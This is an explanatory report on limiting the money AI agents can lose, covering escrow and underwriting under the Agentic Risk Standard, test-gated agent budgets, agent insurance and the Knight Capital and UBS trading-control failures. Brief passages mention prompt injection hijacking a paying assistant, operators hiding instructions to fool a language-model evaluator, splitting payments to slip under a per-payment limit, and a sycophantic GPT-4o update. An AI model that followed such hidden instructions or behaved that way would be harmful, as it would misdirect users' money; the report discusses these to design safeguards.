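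A bank that blocks the AI agents it detects sets their spending limit to zero. Blocking makes more sense for a bank account than for a card. A card token exposes only what its limit allows, but an agent with a customer's password can reach everything the customer can, including savings, and can send transfers that are difficult to recover.

Blocking agents also prevents customers from using them for harmless tasks, such as paying a regular bill. A bank has to recognize an agent to block it, which is hard when the agent signs in with the customer's own username and password. A bank that offered customers a separate login for agents, with its own limit, would give them less reason to share their passwords.

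### The AI AGENT Act

A U.S. Senate bill, the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), S. 5051, would require some platforms to provide that kind of access. Senator Mark Warner introduced it on July 21, 2026, and it was still pending in the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation when the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) analyzed it later that month.

The bill would let users appoint an agent to act for them on covered online platforms, on the same terms as the user. Platforms would have to provide a separate interface for registered agents and couldn't simply exclude them, as Amazon now does. They could still set security conditions and revoke an agent's access. Agent providers would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission, follow users' instructions, avoid foreseeable harm and keep records of what their agents did. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would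 identify or develop standards for proving that a user had given an agent limited permission and for withdrawing that permission.

None of this would cap what a user can lose. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill doesn't settle when an agent can legally bind its user, or how users, sellers, platforms and providers should divide the loss when an agent acts without authorization. In the firm's example, a user asks for a good hotel in New York and the agent books one that costs far more than the user expected. The duty to follow instructions might give that user an argument against the agent's provider. But the hotel would have supplied the room the agent booked, and the user would still have to persuade someone else to pay the difference.

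## Escrow and collateral: the Agentic Risk Standard

With escrow and collateral, a third party holds money before the agent starts work, which partly settles who pays if the agent makes a mistake. Collateral also gives the agent's operator, the person or company that runs it, a reason to prevent the loss.

### Why people who can't pay take less care

A person is "judgment proof" if they can't pay the full amount they owe for harm they have caused. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that such people take less care to prevent accidents. Someone with $30,000 who could cause $100,000 of harm can lose only $30,000, so they take only as much care as a $30,000 accident would justify.

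In Shavell's model, a person spends *x* on care, and the probability of an accident, *p*(*x*), falls as *x* rises. If an accident does harm *h*, the best level of care for everyone together minimizes

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *h*

A person with assets *y*, which are less than *h*, has only *y* to lose. If they are liable for any harm they cause and care only about their average costs, they minimize

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *y*

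Suppose a $2,000 safeguard would cut the chance of a $100,000 accident from 5 percent to 1 percent. It prevents $4,000 of expected harm, so it is worth buying. But a person with $30,000 can lose at most $30,000, so the safeguard saves them only 4% × $30,000 = $1,200, and they don't buy it. They also have little reason to buy liability insurance. If they insured the full $100,000, 70 percent of the premium would cover harm that would otherwise fall on the victim.

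An AI agent has no assets of its own to lose, so the incentive has to apply to its operator, who decides how thoroughly to test it. Many operators are small companies. An operator known only by a wallet address can disappear after a loss and start again under another address, so even a wealthy one has almost nothing at stake.

A posted bond changes this because the operator can't leave with the money. If the operator in the example had to post a $60,000 bond, the safeguard would save it 4% × $60,000 = $2,400 on average, so it would pay the $2,000. With a bond below $50,000, an operator with nothing else to lose would still not pay for the safeguard.

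A large bond also keeps out operators who would have been careful. Shavell's example is a chemical plant whose accidents could cost several million dollars but whose expected losses are only about $100,000. Requiring its owner to have $2 million would exclude firms able and willing to pay the $100,000. Compulsory insurance lets such firms in, because they pay a premium instead of tying up the whole sum. But *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2005) found that compulsory insurance tends to improve care only when insurers can see how careful their customers are. Otherwise it weakens the incentive to be careful, because the insurer pays for accidents and careless customers pay no higher premium.

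### Escrow for the fee, underwriting for the funds

The Agentic Risk Standard (ARS) combines escrow, collateral and insurance in one set of rules for paying agents. Hua, Peng and colleagues published it as an open-source design in *Quantifying Trust* in April 2026. The standard covers two kinds of job.

In a fee-only job, such as writing a report, the account holder can lose only the fee. ARS holds the fee in escrow until someone has checked the work, then pays the operator or refunds the account holder.

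Other jobs involve entrusted funds, money the agent must control before anyone can check its work. For example, an agent can't exchange currency that is still in escrow. For these jobs, ARS adds an underwriter, a company that charges a premium and promises to reimburse the account holder if the agent fails in a way the agreement covers. The underwriter can require the operator to post collateral first. The fee for the job still goes into escrow.

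ARS doesn't establish whether the account holder authorized the job, but it can use an AP2 mandate as proof. It can also move money through x402, with a separate vault holding the funds.

### A $10 currency exchange

Hua and colleagues illustrate the process with a user named Andy, who wants to exchange 10 US dollars for Canadian dollars.

1. Andy's assistant, itself an AI agent, offers a $0.50 fee for the exchange. The operator asks for $2, and they settle on that. Both sides sign a hash of the agreement, and every later step has to cite it.
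2. The assistant puts the $2 in escrow.
3. The operator asks an underwriter to cover the $10. The underwriter quotes a premium of $0.20 and requires $1 in collateral.
4. Andy pays the premium, and the operator locks up the collateral.
5. The operator's agent receives the $10, makes the exchange through a bank and submits the receipt.
6. An evaluator compares the receipt with the agreement and records whether the job succeeded.

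The evaluator's decision determines where the money goes. The last column applies if the agent loses the whole $10 and the policy covers the failure up to at least that amount.

| Money | If the exchange succeeds | If the agent loses the $10 |
|---|---|---|
| $2 fee | Operator | Andy |
| $0.20 premium | Underwriter | Underwriter |
| $1 collateral | Operator | Goes toward reimbursing Andy |
| $10 entrusted | Andy, in Canadian dollars | Lost, but Andy gets $10 back |

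After a failure, $1 of the reimbursement comes from the collateral and $9 from the underwriter, and Andy loses 20 cents. If the exchange succeeds, he has paid $2.20 to change $10, so these prices are not realistic.

### Releasing the money

The $10 can leave Andy's account only if this condition holds:

assistant signs AND (Andy signs OR underwriter signs) AND (cover is in force OR Andy signs an override)

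If Andy makes the request without an assistant, the first signature is not needed. When cover is in force, the assistant and the underwriter can release the money without asking Andy again, but he must already have approved the premium.

The override lets a job go ahead without cover if the underwriter declined, Andy rejected the premium or the operator refused to post collateral. Andy accepts the whole risk by signing it. The assistant can't sign on his behalf, so a prompt injection that takes over the assistant can't waive the cover. The requirement is therefore a hard limit for the assistant, although Andy can choose to waive it.

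The formula omits the operator's collateral. It treats cover as in force once the underwriter has approved the job and Andy has paid, but the operator posts collateral only after that. If the operator then refuses to post it, the rest of the specification sends the job to the override and leaves Andy with the whole risk. A developer who programmed only the formula would release the money without telling him. The premium refund step also applies only to cancelled jobs, so Andy should make sure the agreement refunds his 20 cents if he goes ahead uncovered.

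### The price of covering $1,000

ARS lets each underwriter choose its own way of setting prices. For their simulation, Hua and colleagues used these formulas:

estimated risk = *p*(1 − *fn*) + (1 − *p*)*fp*

collateral share = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*(estimated risk − *m*)))

collateral = collateral share × *M*

premium = estimated risk × (1 − collateral share) × *M* × (1 + *λ*)

Here *M* is the amount entrusted and *p* is the true probability that the agent loses it. The false negative rate, *fn*, is the share of bad jobs the underwriter mistakes for good ones, and the false positive rate, *fp*, is the share of good jobs it mistakes for bad ones. The operator must post half the amount when the estimated risk equals the midpoint, *m*. The steepness, *s*, determines how sharply the collateral rises around that point. The loading, *λ*, is the underwriter's markup for costs, reserves and profit.

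Suppose an account holder entrusts $1,000 to an agent that fails 2 percent of the time. The underwriter has a false negative rate of 10 percent and a false positive rate of 5 percent. It uses a midpoint of 0.1, a steepness of 50 and a loading of 20 percent.

| Quantity | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated risk | 0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.05 | 6.7% |
| Collateral share | 1 / (1 + e^1.65) | 16.1% |
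| Collateral | 0.161 × $1,000 | $161 |
| Premium | 0.067 × $839 × 1.20 | $67 |

The collateral leaves $839 for the underwriter to cover if the agent fails. The agent's true failure rate is 2 percent, so the expected loss is about $17, and the underwriter charges four times that.

The loading adds only about $11 to the premium, and false alarms account for the rest of the gap. For every job that fails, 49 succeed, so even a 5 percent error rate on those adds 4.9 percentage points to the estimated risk. With no false alarms, the estimated risk would be 1.8 percent, the collateral $16 and the premium $21.

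An account holder who knew that the true failure rate was 2 percent would expect to lose $20 without cover, and would pay the $67 premium only if a $1,000 loss would hurt them badly. In the simulation, users estimate the risk from 100 of the operator's past jobs, so the premium looks worthwhile only if they see at least seven failures. At the true rate, that happens in only about one in 250 samples. A good operator therefore loses the sale because the underwriter can't recognize good operators.

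The formulas also produce odd results for bad operators. If the estimated risk were 20 percent, the collateral would be $993 and the premium only $1.61, because the operator would be covering nearly all of the potential loss itself. That would be very cheap cover for the account holder, but the operator probably wouldn't agree to post $993.

The $161 also gives an operator little incentive to prevent failures. If the operator could otherwise disappear, cutting its failure rate by one percentage point would save it only $1.61 per job, not counting fees lost to failures, but would prevent $10 of expected loss. And because the account holder pays the premium in ARS, a careless operator is penalized for its higher risk only through extra collateral and lost customers.

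### What 5,000 simulated jobs showed

Hua and colleagues simulated 5,000 jobs with entrusted funds. Half the jobs involved less than about $55, and a few involved much more. Operators failed 15 percent of the time on average, and each failure lost the whole amount. Operators agreed to post very small collateral 90 percent of the time, but agreed to post the full amount only 10 percent of the time. When an operator refused, the user cancelled the job half the time and went ahead without cover the other half. Under these rules, the operator in the $1,000 example would refuse about 23 percent of the time.

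With a perfect estimate of risk and no loading, 44.6 percent of users bought cover and user losses fell by 61 percent. When the loading doubled the premium, 12.6 percent bought cover and losses fell by 24 percent.

These figures leave out the premiums. With no loading and perfect estimates, users pay the underwriter as much, on average, as it pays back to them. Cover still protects them from a large loss, but as a group they gain money only from the operators' collateral and from risky jobs that never go ahead.

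The underwriter finished $1,412 in debt with no loading and $3,419 ahead with a loading of 10 percent. Hua and colleagues conclude that a premium equal to the expected loss isn't enough. That's sensible, but a single run is poor evidence for it. By their formulas, an underwriter with no loading breaks even on average, so the $1,412 debt could be bad luck. A loading is needed because an underwriter without one has no reserve to cover its losses when its luck is bad.

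False negatives did much more damage. An underwriter that missed every bad job and raised no false alarms estimated the risk at zero, so it charged nothing for cover, and 82 percent of users took it. User losses fell most, by as much as 91 percent in this part of the experiment, while the underwriter was going broke. It ended up $67,483 in debt.

In the simulation, collateral reduced the number of failures by 7 to 31 percent, depending on how the underwriter set it. All of the reduction came from users cancelling jobs when the operator refused to post collateral. Each operator's failure rate was fixed, so the simulation doesn't test Shavell's main argument for a bond, which is that it makes operators take more care.

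Hua and colleagues say they didn't try to match real failure rates. The 61 percent isn't a forecast, because they chose the failure rate, the operators' willingness to post collateral and the users' response to a refusal. Researchers can use a simulation like this to check that the rules fit together and to find which mistakes ruin an underwriter under given assumptions. Hua and colleagues say the main obstacle is pricing risk. t54's founder, Chandler Fang, told Fortune that the paper was a first step and that more detailed risk models should follow (Lichtenberg, 2026, *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?*).

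Some of the paper's authors have a commercial interest in the idea. Fang and another author work at t54, which sells identity checks, risk controls and settlement for agents and plans to offer them credit. A third works on Virtuals' Agent Commerce Protocol, an escrow system for agents, and ARS follows that system's approach to fees. t54 raised $5 million in February from investors that included Virtuals Ventures, according to The Block's *Ripple, Franklin Templeton join $5 million seed round* (2026). The other authors are at Microsoft Research, Columbia, Google DeepMind and Stanford. Anyone can check the formulas, but a test on real jobs by people without a commercial interest would be more useful than another simulation.

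### Who decides that a job has failed

The evaluator's decision controls the fee, the collateral and the claim, so a mistake misdirects all three. Andy's exchange is easy to judge because the receipt shows the amount and the time. But the operator supplies the receipt, so the evaluator should confirm it with the bank.

A written report is harder to evaluate. An operator may deliver something useless that meets every listed requirement, or a customer may reject good work to avoid paying. A language model could evaluate thousands of reports cheaply, but the operator could hide instructions to the model in the text. Zhang and colleagues call the underlying problem "payment-service decoupling", meaning that the payment can go through correctly without the customer getting the intended service. How well escrow prevents this depends on how accurately the evaluator judges the service.

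Trading is harder still, because an agent can follow its instructions and lose half the money. If the underwriter covers market losses, an operator who earns more from successful trades has a reason to take bigger risks. If it covers only losses from violated instructions, the account holder bears ordinary market losses, which may be much larger. ARS requires the parties to agree on the criteria beforehand, but Hua and colleagues leave open which disputes software can settle and which need a person or a court.

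### One fault in thousands of agents

The simulation treats each failure as independent. Suppose an underwriter covers 10,000 jobs like the $1,000 example and collects about $674,000 in premiums. At a 2 percent failure rate, it expects 200 failures, which would cost it $168,000 after collateral. If the failures are independent, the actual number will almost certainly be between 150 and 250.

But if the agents all use the same language model, a faulty update could affect them all at once. At a failure rate of 20 percent, the underwriter would owe about $1.68 million and be $1 million short. It would start losing money once the rate passed 8 percent.

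This concern is realistic because three companies' models account for more than 80 percent of deployments, according to Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. In 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o to be more agreeable and withdrew the update a week later because the model had become sycophantic. An update that made agents more willing to accept a seller's terms could cause losses for many account holders in the same week. Trout and colleagues add that failures might not spread so widely, because each provider offers several model families with different weaknesses and most developers keep a backup from another provider. A backup helps if a model stops working, but probably not if it keeps working and makes bad decisions.

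ARS lets the underwriter choose whether to lock up reserves for claims. Without locked reserves, the underwriter too may lack the assets to pay an account holder's valid claim. An underwriter could reduce this risk by limiting how much it covers on any one model, but operators would then have to disclose which model they use and any change to it.

### Claims above the limit

The underwriter pays the smaller of the loss and the coverage limit, so an account holder with a valid claim ends up losing

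loss − min(loss, coverage limit) + premium

The coverage limit caps what the underwriter can lose on the job, but it caps the account holder's loss only if the total loss can't exceed the limit. In a simple $1,000 exchange with a $1,000 limit, the account holder can lose no more than the premium, provided the policy covers the failure and the underwriter pays.

Lichtenberg gives an example where that might not hold. An account holder asks an agent to convert $10,000 into Canadian dollars, and the agent makes an unauthorized leveraged bet instead. If the bet loses $15,000 and the limit is $10,000, the account holder has to cover the other $5,000 unless the broker absorbs it. Every simulated failure lost exactly the amount entrusted, so the simulation didn't test how ARS would handle a larger loss.

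### Budgets that depend on test scores

If ARS uses tests of an agent at all, it uses them to set the price of cover. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (Baxi, 2026) proposes using them to set the agent's budget. An agent gets three scores, for obeying constraints, resisting false information and changing its position when it should. Each score qualifies the agent for a tier, and the lowest tier sets its budget. If two scores qualify an agent for $10,000 and the third for $100, it gets $100.

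Scores decay over time, so an agent must retake the tests to keep its budget. Suppose a tier requires 0.60 and an agent's lowest score is 0.80. At a decay rate of 1 percent a day, the agent falls below the requirement after 29 days. Agents also face random audits, more often in higher tiers, and any change to the model cancels its certificate. An update like GPT-4o's would therefore cancel the certificate, but only if the provider disclosed it.

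An agent that delegates a task remains liable for the result, and the agent it hires must itself qualify for the task's tier. This prevents an agent with a $100 budget from using the authority of one with a $10,000 budget.

Baxi proves that an agent's exposure can't exceed the budget for its tier. The proof is short because "exposure" means the penalties written into the agent's contracts, and the system refuses any contract that would put them over budget. This doesn't cap the actual harm, so an agent with a $100 penalty can still do $5,000 of damage. The proof also wrongly assumes that an agent's exposure drops whenever its tier does. An agent might sign contracts with $10,000 in penalties and then fall to the $100 tier as its scores decay, while those contracts remain in force. The system would have to cancel or reassign them, or not treat $100 as the limit until they ended.

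More importantly, the scores may not predict financial losses, because they come from Baxi's own earlier tests, which didn't involve spending money. Baxi says the tests measure independent qualities that have little to do with a model's general ability, but some of the evidence comes from only nine models, too few to rule out a substantial relationship. The design also excludes any task that software can't check, which avoids the disputes over evaluation that ARS faces but rules out most written reports and open-ended research.

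The two designs would work well together because a tested budget limits how much an account holder entrusts to an agent, and collateral and underwriting help pay for the agent's losses within that budget.

### Insurance on sale in 2026

Insurers already sell cover for AI agents, though mostly to companies and mostly against claims by other people. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, compared 26 policies, endorsements and exclusions. These are some of the products on sale:

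| Insurer or agency | What it offers | Limit or start date |
|---|---|---|
| AIUC | Liability cover for agents, tied to an audit | $50 million |
| Armilla | Liability cover for model errors and agent failures | $25 million since January 2026 |
| Testudo | Liability cover for mid-sized companies | Since January 2026 |
| HSB, part of Munich Re | Liability cover for small businesses | Since March 2026 |
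| Munich Re | Backing for a company's guarantee that its AI will perform | Since 2018 |

AIUC's approach is the closest to Baxi's. Fortune (2025) reported that its auditors try to make an agent fail, leak data or act dangerously, and that the price of its insurance reflects how safe the system is. If the audit predicts real losses, this pricing also meets Shavell's condition for insurance to improve care, because an operator that fixes a fault found in the audit should pay less.

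A company without such a policy may or may not already be covered. Trout and colleagues report that as of March 2026, more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to agents was in policies that neither mentioned AI nor priced it. Trout works for AIUC, which benefits if companies decide those policies aren't enough. But other insurers are indeed excluding AI. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to use standard wording to exclude generative AI from general liability policies, and W. R. Berkley has filed a broader exclusion for several kinds of liability policy.

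Even the policies written for AI may cover less than their advertising suggests. Leung and colleagues counted a risk as covered if the insurer's public materials named it or described it broadly enough, and they warn that the contracts could be narrower. They found no product that covers the combined losses of many customers when a shared model fails. Trout and colleagues say insurers currently deal with that risk by excluding failures at the model's provider and keeping coverage limits in the tens of millions of dollars.

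When an agent causes a loss, the companies involved may disagree about who should claim. The business can blame the agent's developer, and the developer can reply that the business set the agent up wrongly (Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*). Armilla's chief executive, Karthik Ramakrishnan, expects cyber policies to pay for some agent losses, but told Reuters that cases with no attacker or stolen login would be harder (Cyber Daily). These would include an agent buying fifty lamps by mistake.

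Insurers also have few past claims to help them set prices, as Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) notes. When Leung and colleagues made their comparison, Armilla and AIUC had each been selling this cover for less than two years, and no insurer had published its losses on it. Without that record, an underwriter for ARS would have to guess the error rates that determined whether the premium was $21 or $67.

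## Knight Capital in 2012 and the US market access rule

Insurers have few records of losses caused by AI agents, but trading firms have been losing money to their own software for much longer. On August 1, 2012, a faulty program at Knight Capital, a stockbroker in New Jersey, sent millions of unintended orders. Knight lost more than $460 million from about 45 minutes of trading. The firm had set limits on some of its positions, and a federal rule already required brokers to reject orders that exceeded their limits.

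The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, investigated. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes that morning in detail. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

### What an order router does

Suppose a customer asks a broker to buy 1,000 shares, and no single exchange has that many for sale at a good price. The broker's order router, the program that decides where to send orders, might buy 400 shares on one exchange, 350 on another and 250 on a third. Brokers call the customer's order the parent order and the smaller ones child orders.

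The router has to count the shares its child orders have bought and stop at 1,000, because the customer won't pay for any more and the broker will be left holding the extra. The parent order therefore works like a cumulative budget, with each child order as a payment from it.

Knight handled about 10 percent of all trading in listed US shares, and its router, SMARS, handled 1 percent or more.

### The eighth server

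SMARS once had a feature called Power Peg, which counted the shares its child orders had traded and stopped sending orders when the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005, programmers moved the counting function to an earlier point in SMARS and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked. After the move, Power Peg could no longer stop when a parent order was complete, but this did no harm while it was switched off.

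In the summer of 2012, the New York Stock Exchange was about to start a new program for small investors' orders, and Knight wrote code so that its customers could take part. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused Power Peg's flag, a yes-or-no setting attached to an order. A "yes" sent the order to the new program if the server had the new code, but started Power Peg if the server still had the old code.

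Knight began installing the new code on July 27, a few servers at a time. SMARS ran on eight servers, and a technician missed one. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

The first warnings came at 8:01 a.m. on August 1. Some customers had sent orders for early trading, and one of Knight's internal systems began emailing a group of staff about an error, "Power Peg disabled." It sent 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff didn't usually read them.

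When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth started Power Peg, which kept sending child orders regardless of how many shares it had already traded. Another part of Knight's system kept a running total and had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but it didn't pass that information to SMARS, so the total couldn't stop the child orders.

Knight's technology staff looked for the fault while SMARS kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, as would be sensible for most new faults. That code had kept Power Peg switched off, so new orders began to start Power Peg on those servers too.

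| Result of about 45 minutes' trading | Amount |
|---|---|
| Customer orders that started it | 212 |
| Trades | Over 4 million, in 154 stocks |
| Shares traded | Over 397 million |
| Shares Knight now owned | About $3.5 billion, in 80 stocks |
| Shares Knight had sold without owning them | About $3.15 billion, in 74 stocks |
| Eventual loss | Over $460 million |

The average trade was for about 99 shares, so a limit on the size of each order would have done almost nothing. An AI agent can get past a per-payment limit in the same way by making fifty $20 payments.

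Knight bore the loss itself, since its customers had placed only 212 small orders. But its trading also moved prices for everyone else. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10 percent while Knight accounted for over half the trading. As a result, some other traders got worse prices and some got better ones.

### What the rule required

The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule, in November 2010. Brokers had to comply with most of it from July 2011 and with the rest from the end of November 2011. It applies to any broker that can send orders directly to an exchange or that lets customers send orders under its name. The SEC said in the release announcing the rule that brokers should control the risks of such access "so as not to jeopardize their own financial condition", that of other firms or the stability of the financial system.

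The market access rule (Code of Federal Regulations, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, 2011) requires two kinds of financial check. A broker's controls must prevent orders that exceed "pre-set credit or capital thresholds in the aggregate" for each customer and for the broker itself. They must also prevent erroneous orders by rejecting any that fall outside appropriate price or size limits or appear to be duplicates. The broker can apply the price and size limits to single orders or to all orders in a short period. Both checks must reject the order, so alerting a supervisor after the trade isn't enough.

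The rule also requires the checks to be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so a trading firm that uses a broker's connection can't control its own credit limit. A broker can hand certain regulatory checks to a customer that is itself a registered broker, but not the financial checks. At least once a year, the broker must review how well its controls work, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

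This is the kind of hard limit an AI agent needs, with two differences. First, the rule requires "appropriate" thresholds and "reasonably designed" controls but gives no figures, so each broker has to choose its own numbers and defend them later. Second, a capital threshold usually limits how much a firm has at risk, rather than how much it can lose. A broker with $100 million of unwanted shares can sell them again, perhaps for $93 million, and lose $7 million.

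### Why Knight's limits didn't stop SMARS

Knight had at least five controls that might have helped.

| Control | What it covered | Why it didn't stop the orders |
|---|---|---|
| Checks for erroneous orders | Customers' orders on their way to SMARS | SMARS created the extra orders after these checks |
| Price limit of 9.5 percent from the best quote | Many parent orders and their child orders | It didn't apply to orders that arrived before the open for the opening auction, as the 212 had |
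| Position limits | Some of Knight's trading groups | They ignored orders that hadn't yet traded |
| $2 million position limit | The "33 Account", where unmatched trades went | Knight hadn't connected it to order entry |
| PMON, a monitoring screen | Positions, after each trade | It couldn't block orders and relied on someone watching |

The $2 million limit is the most striking because it was on the right account. Knight used the 33 Account to temporarily hold shares that its systems couldn't match to a customer's order, and the unwanted shares piled up there for about 45 minutes. But exceeding the limit didn't stop SMARS from sending more orders.

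Senior staff saw the position growing when the market opened. PMON showed the position but not the limit, so they had to know the limit already. It gave no automatic alerts, and it lagged when trading was heavy, which made its reports inaccurate. The 33 Account also held positions from several other sources, so nobody could tell quickly where the new ones came from. Giving each agent a separate vault, as Fireblocks advises, avoids this problem because a sudden change in one vault points to one agent.

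Knight was able to build a limit that worked. The SEC mentions in a footnote that certain strategies in one trading group shut down automatically when they exceeded their limits on profit and loss, but SMARS had no similar control.

The firm's compliance reviews didn't catch this either. Before the rule took effect, compliance staff listed Knight's existing controls, confirmed that they worked as intended and concluded that the firm complied. They didn't consider what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned. A review that checks only existing controls can fail to notice that one is missing.

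Knight also had an earlier warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system and added an item to a checklist, but it didn't consider whether its other systems could send erroneous orders for other reasons.

### What an earlier halt might have saved

Knight lost about $10 million for each minute that SMARS kept trading. Its final positions came to $6.65 billion, counting both the shares it owned and those it owed, so they grew by an average of $148 million a minute and cost Knight about 7 cents on the dollar. Applying those averages to an earlier halt gives the following:

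| When trading stops | Positions | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| At $2 million of positions, after 0.8 seconds | $2 million | $140,000 |
| After one minute | $148 million | $10 million |
| At $500 million of positions, after 3.4 minutes | $500 million | $35 million |
| After five minutes | $740 million | $51 million |
| After 45 minutes, as happened | $6.65 billion | $460 million |

All the rows except the last are illustrations, because the losses didn't accrue evenly. Knight's own buying pushed prices up and its selling pushed them down, so the later trades were probably at worse prices. The pace probably also rose when the other seven servers started running Power Peg. For both reasons, an early halt would probably have cost less than the table shows. But Knight would still have had to close the positions it held at that point, and the prices it would have got are unknown.

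The first row also assumes an immediate halt. On these averages, Knight was adding almost $2.5 million of positions every second. A limit that counted only completed trades would have overshot by that much for each second the trade reports took to arrive. To avoid this, the check has to count each order before it is sent, as Cui and colleagues do with Bitcoin withdrawals.

A hard limit of $2 million might have been too tight. The 33 Account held leftovers from ordinary business, and a busy day could have pushed it over the limit and stopped legitimate trading. A limit of $500 million would have left 250 times as much room and still cut the loss in the illustration by more than 90 percent. Even a limit that loose, if connected to the router, would have protected Knight far better than its $2 million limit, which was not connected.

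### The penalty, and what became of Knight

The SEC found that Knight had broken the market access rule in several ways. The firm had no adequate check at the point where orders left SMARS, and no firm-wide capital threshold that could stop them. Its written description of its controls was incomplete. It also had no adequate procedures for installing software or responding to problems, and staff lacked clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. After the incident, exchanges introduced kill switches, which make it easier to disconnect a system once someone has decided to do so.

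The chief executive's certificate was defective because it stated that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, not that its controls complied. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error and that he believed he was certifying the controls. Knight also broke short-selling rules by selling shares it didn't own without marking the orders as short sales or arranging to borrow the shares.

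Knight paid a $12 million penalty, accepted a formal censure and agreed to hire an independent consultant to review its software development and risk controls. The case was the first brought under the market access rule, according to the SEC (2013).

Knight lost $460 million of its own money, and the later penalty was under 3 percent of that. With its own money at stake, Knight had a strong reason to connect its limits, but the people reviewing them didn't see that they were unconnected. Shavell's model, in which people take too little care when they can't pay for the harm they cause, therefore doesn't explain this case well.

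The SEC pointed out that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the event. Acting on the emails or retesting Power Peg in 2005 could also have prevented it. Each of these would have caught this particular mistake. A capital threshold connected to SMARS would have limited the damage from this mistake and from others that nobody had thought of, though it wouldn't have prevented the mistake itself.

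The losses pushed Knight to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). On July 1, 2013, its parent company combined with the trading firm GETCO to form KCG Holdings.

### Limits set too high, or skipped

Regulators still find brokers whose limits are too loose to be effective or don't cover every order. The *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, lists faults in their market access controls. Some brokers set thresholds that were unreasonable for their business or had no record of why they chose them. Some left certain types of order out of their price checks. Others raised a limit for the day but had no procedure for restoring it, or let an exchange set their limits.

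FINRA also criticizes brokers for relying on several separate control systems without considering the total. This is the AP2 budget problem, in which two verifiers each approve $600 under one $1,000 budget.

The list has no counts, so it doesn't show what share of brokers have any of these faults. FindKnowDo's *Broker-Dealer Settles Nasdaq Texas Charges for Market-Access Control Failures* describes one broker's settlement with Nasdaq Texas, an exchange. The broker had a control meant to catch orders that were large for a given stock, but had set it at 500 percent of the stock's average daily volume. For a stock that trades a million shares a day, the control would not have caught an order for 4.9 million. The broker later cut the figure to 30 percent, which would catch any order over 300,000 shares.

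The broker's price control was loose too. For shares above $50, it allowed orders up to 5 percent away from the market price, although the exchange's guideline makes trades more than 3 percent away eligible for cancellation. For a time, the control also didn't apply to orders amended electronically, so a client could have sent an ordinary order and then changed its price to one the control would have rejected.

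FindKnowDo doesn't name the broker, but the details match those in FX News Group's *Nasdaq Texas fines TD Securities (USA) LLC for alleged rule violations*. TD Securities had taken over the original firm, Cowen, and the faults lasted from November 2021 to April 2026. The fine was $85,000, or $225,000 including a related case. FX News Group reports no relevant disciplinary history, but FindKnowDo reports that the exchange counted earlier settlements against the firm. In those settlements, in September 2023, Cowen had said it had fixed or was fixing some of the same faults, but they had not been fixed.

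Credit limits can also be too high. Global Execution Brokers, which gives other brokers access to the market, set each client's credit threshold with a formula that ignored the client's financial condition. Some thresholds were so high for those clients that they "did not meaningfully limit the potential financial exposure", according to FX News Group's *Cboe imposes $75k fine on Global Execution Brokers*. Cboe, which runs several US exchanges, dates the settlement to March 31, 2026. FindKnowDo's *FINRA Fines Firm Over Deficient Documentation on Risk Controls* describes another broker that couldn't explain its thresholds. FINRA concluded that some appeared too high to serve their purpose, and the broker paid $675,000 in total, including related cases.

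### A four-cent warrant at $4,500

Cboe's *In the Matter of UBS Securities LLC* describes a case closer to Knight's, in which a control worked and the order then went past it. On March 7, 2025, UBS received an order to buy 100,000 warrants, securities that give the holder the right to buy shares at a set price. Sellers were asking about 4 cents each, so the order should have cost about $4,100.

1. UBS's volume control paused the order because it was large for that warrant, and flagged it for staff to review.
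2. Staff released it. They could have set a maximum price by hand, but UBS didn't require them to, and they didn't.
3. UBS's software split the order into child orders and gave each one a price limit based on the best quotes at that moment.
4. As the child orders went in, the lowest asking price rose. The next child order's limit was based on the higher price, so it rose too.
5. The warrants traded above $4,500.

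UBS had designed its system so that orders released by staff skipped the later checks in its router. A separate safeguard stopped child orders whose prices had moved too far, but it covered only securities with official limits on price moves, called price bands, which warrants don't have.

The highest price on that exchange was $4,583.56, so a single warrant cost more than the whole order should have. Every child order had a price limit, but the limit rose with the price, which the order itself was driving up. FINRA suggests comparing the price of each child order with the price when the first one was sent. If UBS had set a limit 10 percent above the opening 4.1 cents, it would have stopped buying at about 4.5 cents.

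UBS was luckier than Knight, because the exchanges cancelled every trade made in those few minutes at 4 cents or more. UBS settled the case, which Cboe dates to August 5, 2026, without admitting or denying the charges. It paid $15,000, plus another $15,000 in a related case.

UBS had also paid $120,000 in November 2021 over controls meant to prevent erroneous orders. Cboe's *Disciplinary Decision* (2022) records that Global Execution Brokers paid $10,000 under the market access rule in August 2022. The period covered by the firm's later case began four months afterwards. If FindKnowDo is right about Cowen, all three named firms had settled similar charges before. These are only a few of the cases since Knight, and exchanges may be more likely to punish a firm they have already fined, so repeat offenders could be rarer among brokers in general. But a fine evidently doesn't guarantee that a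 broker fixes its limits.

FINRA recommends that brokers regularly test whether their hard blocks trigger when an order crosses a threshold. At Knight, such a test would have had to start inside SMARS with a simulated child order large enough to take the 33 Account over $2 million, and that order would have gone through.

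## Citigroup in 2022: warnings, hard blocks and kill switches

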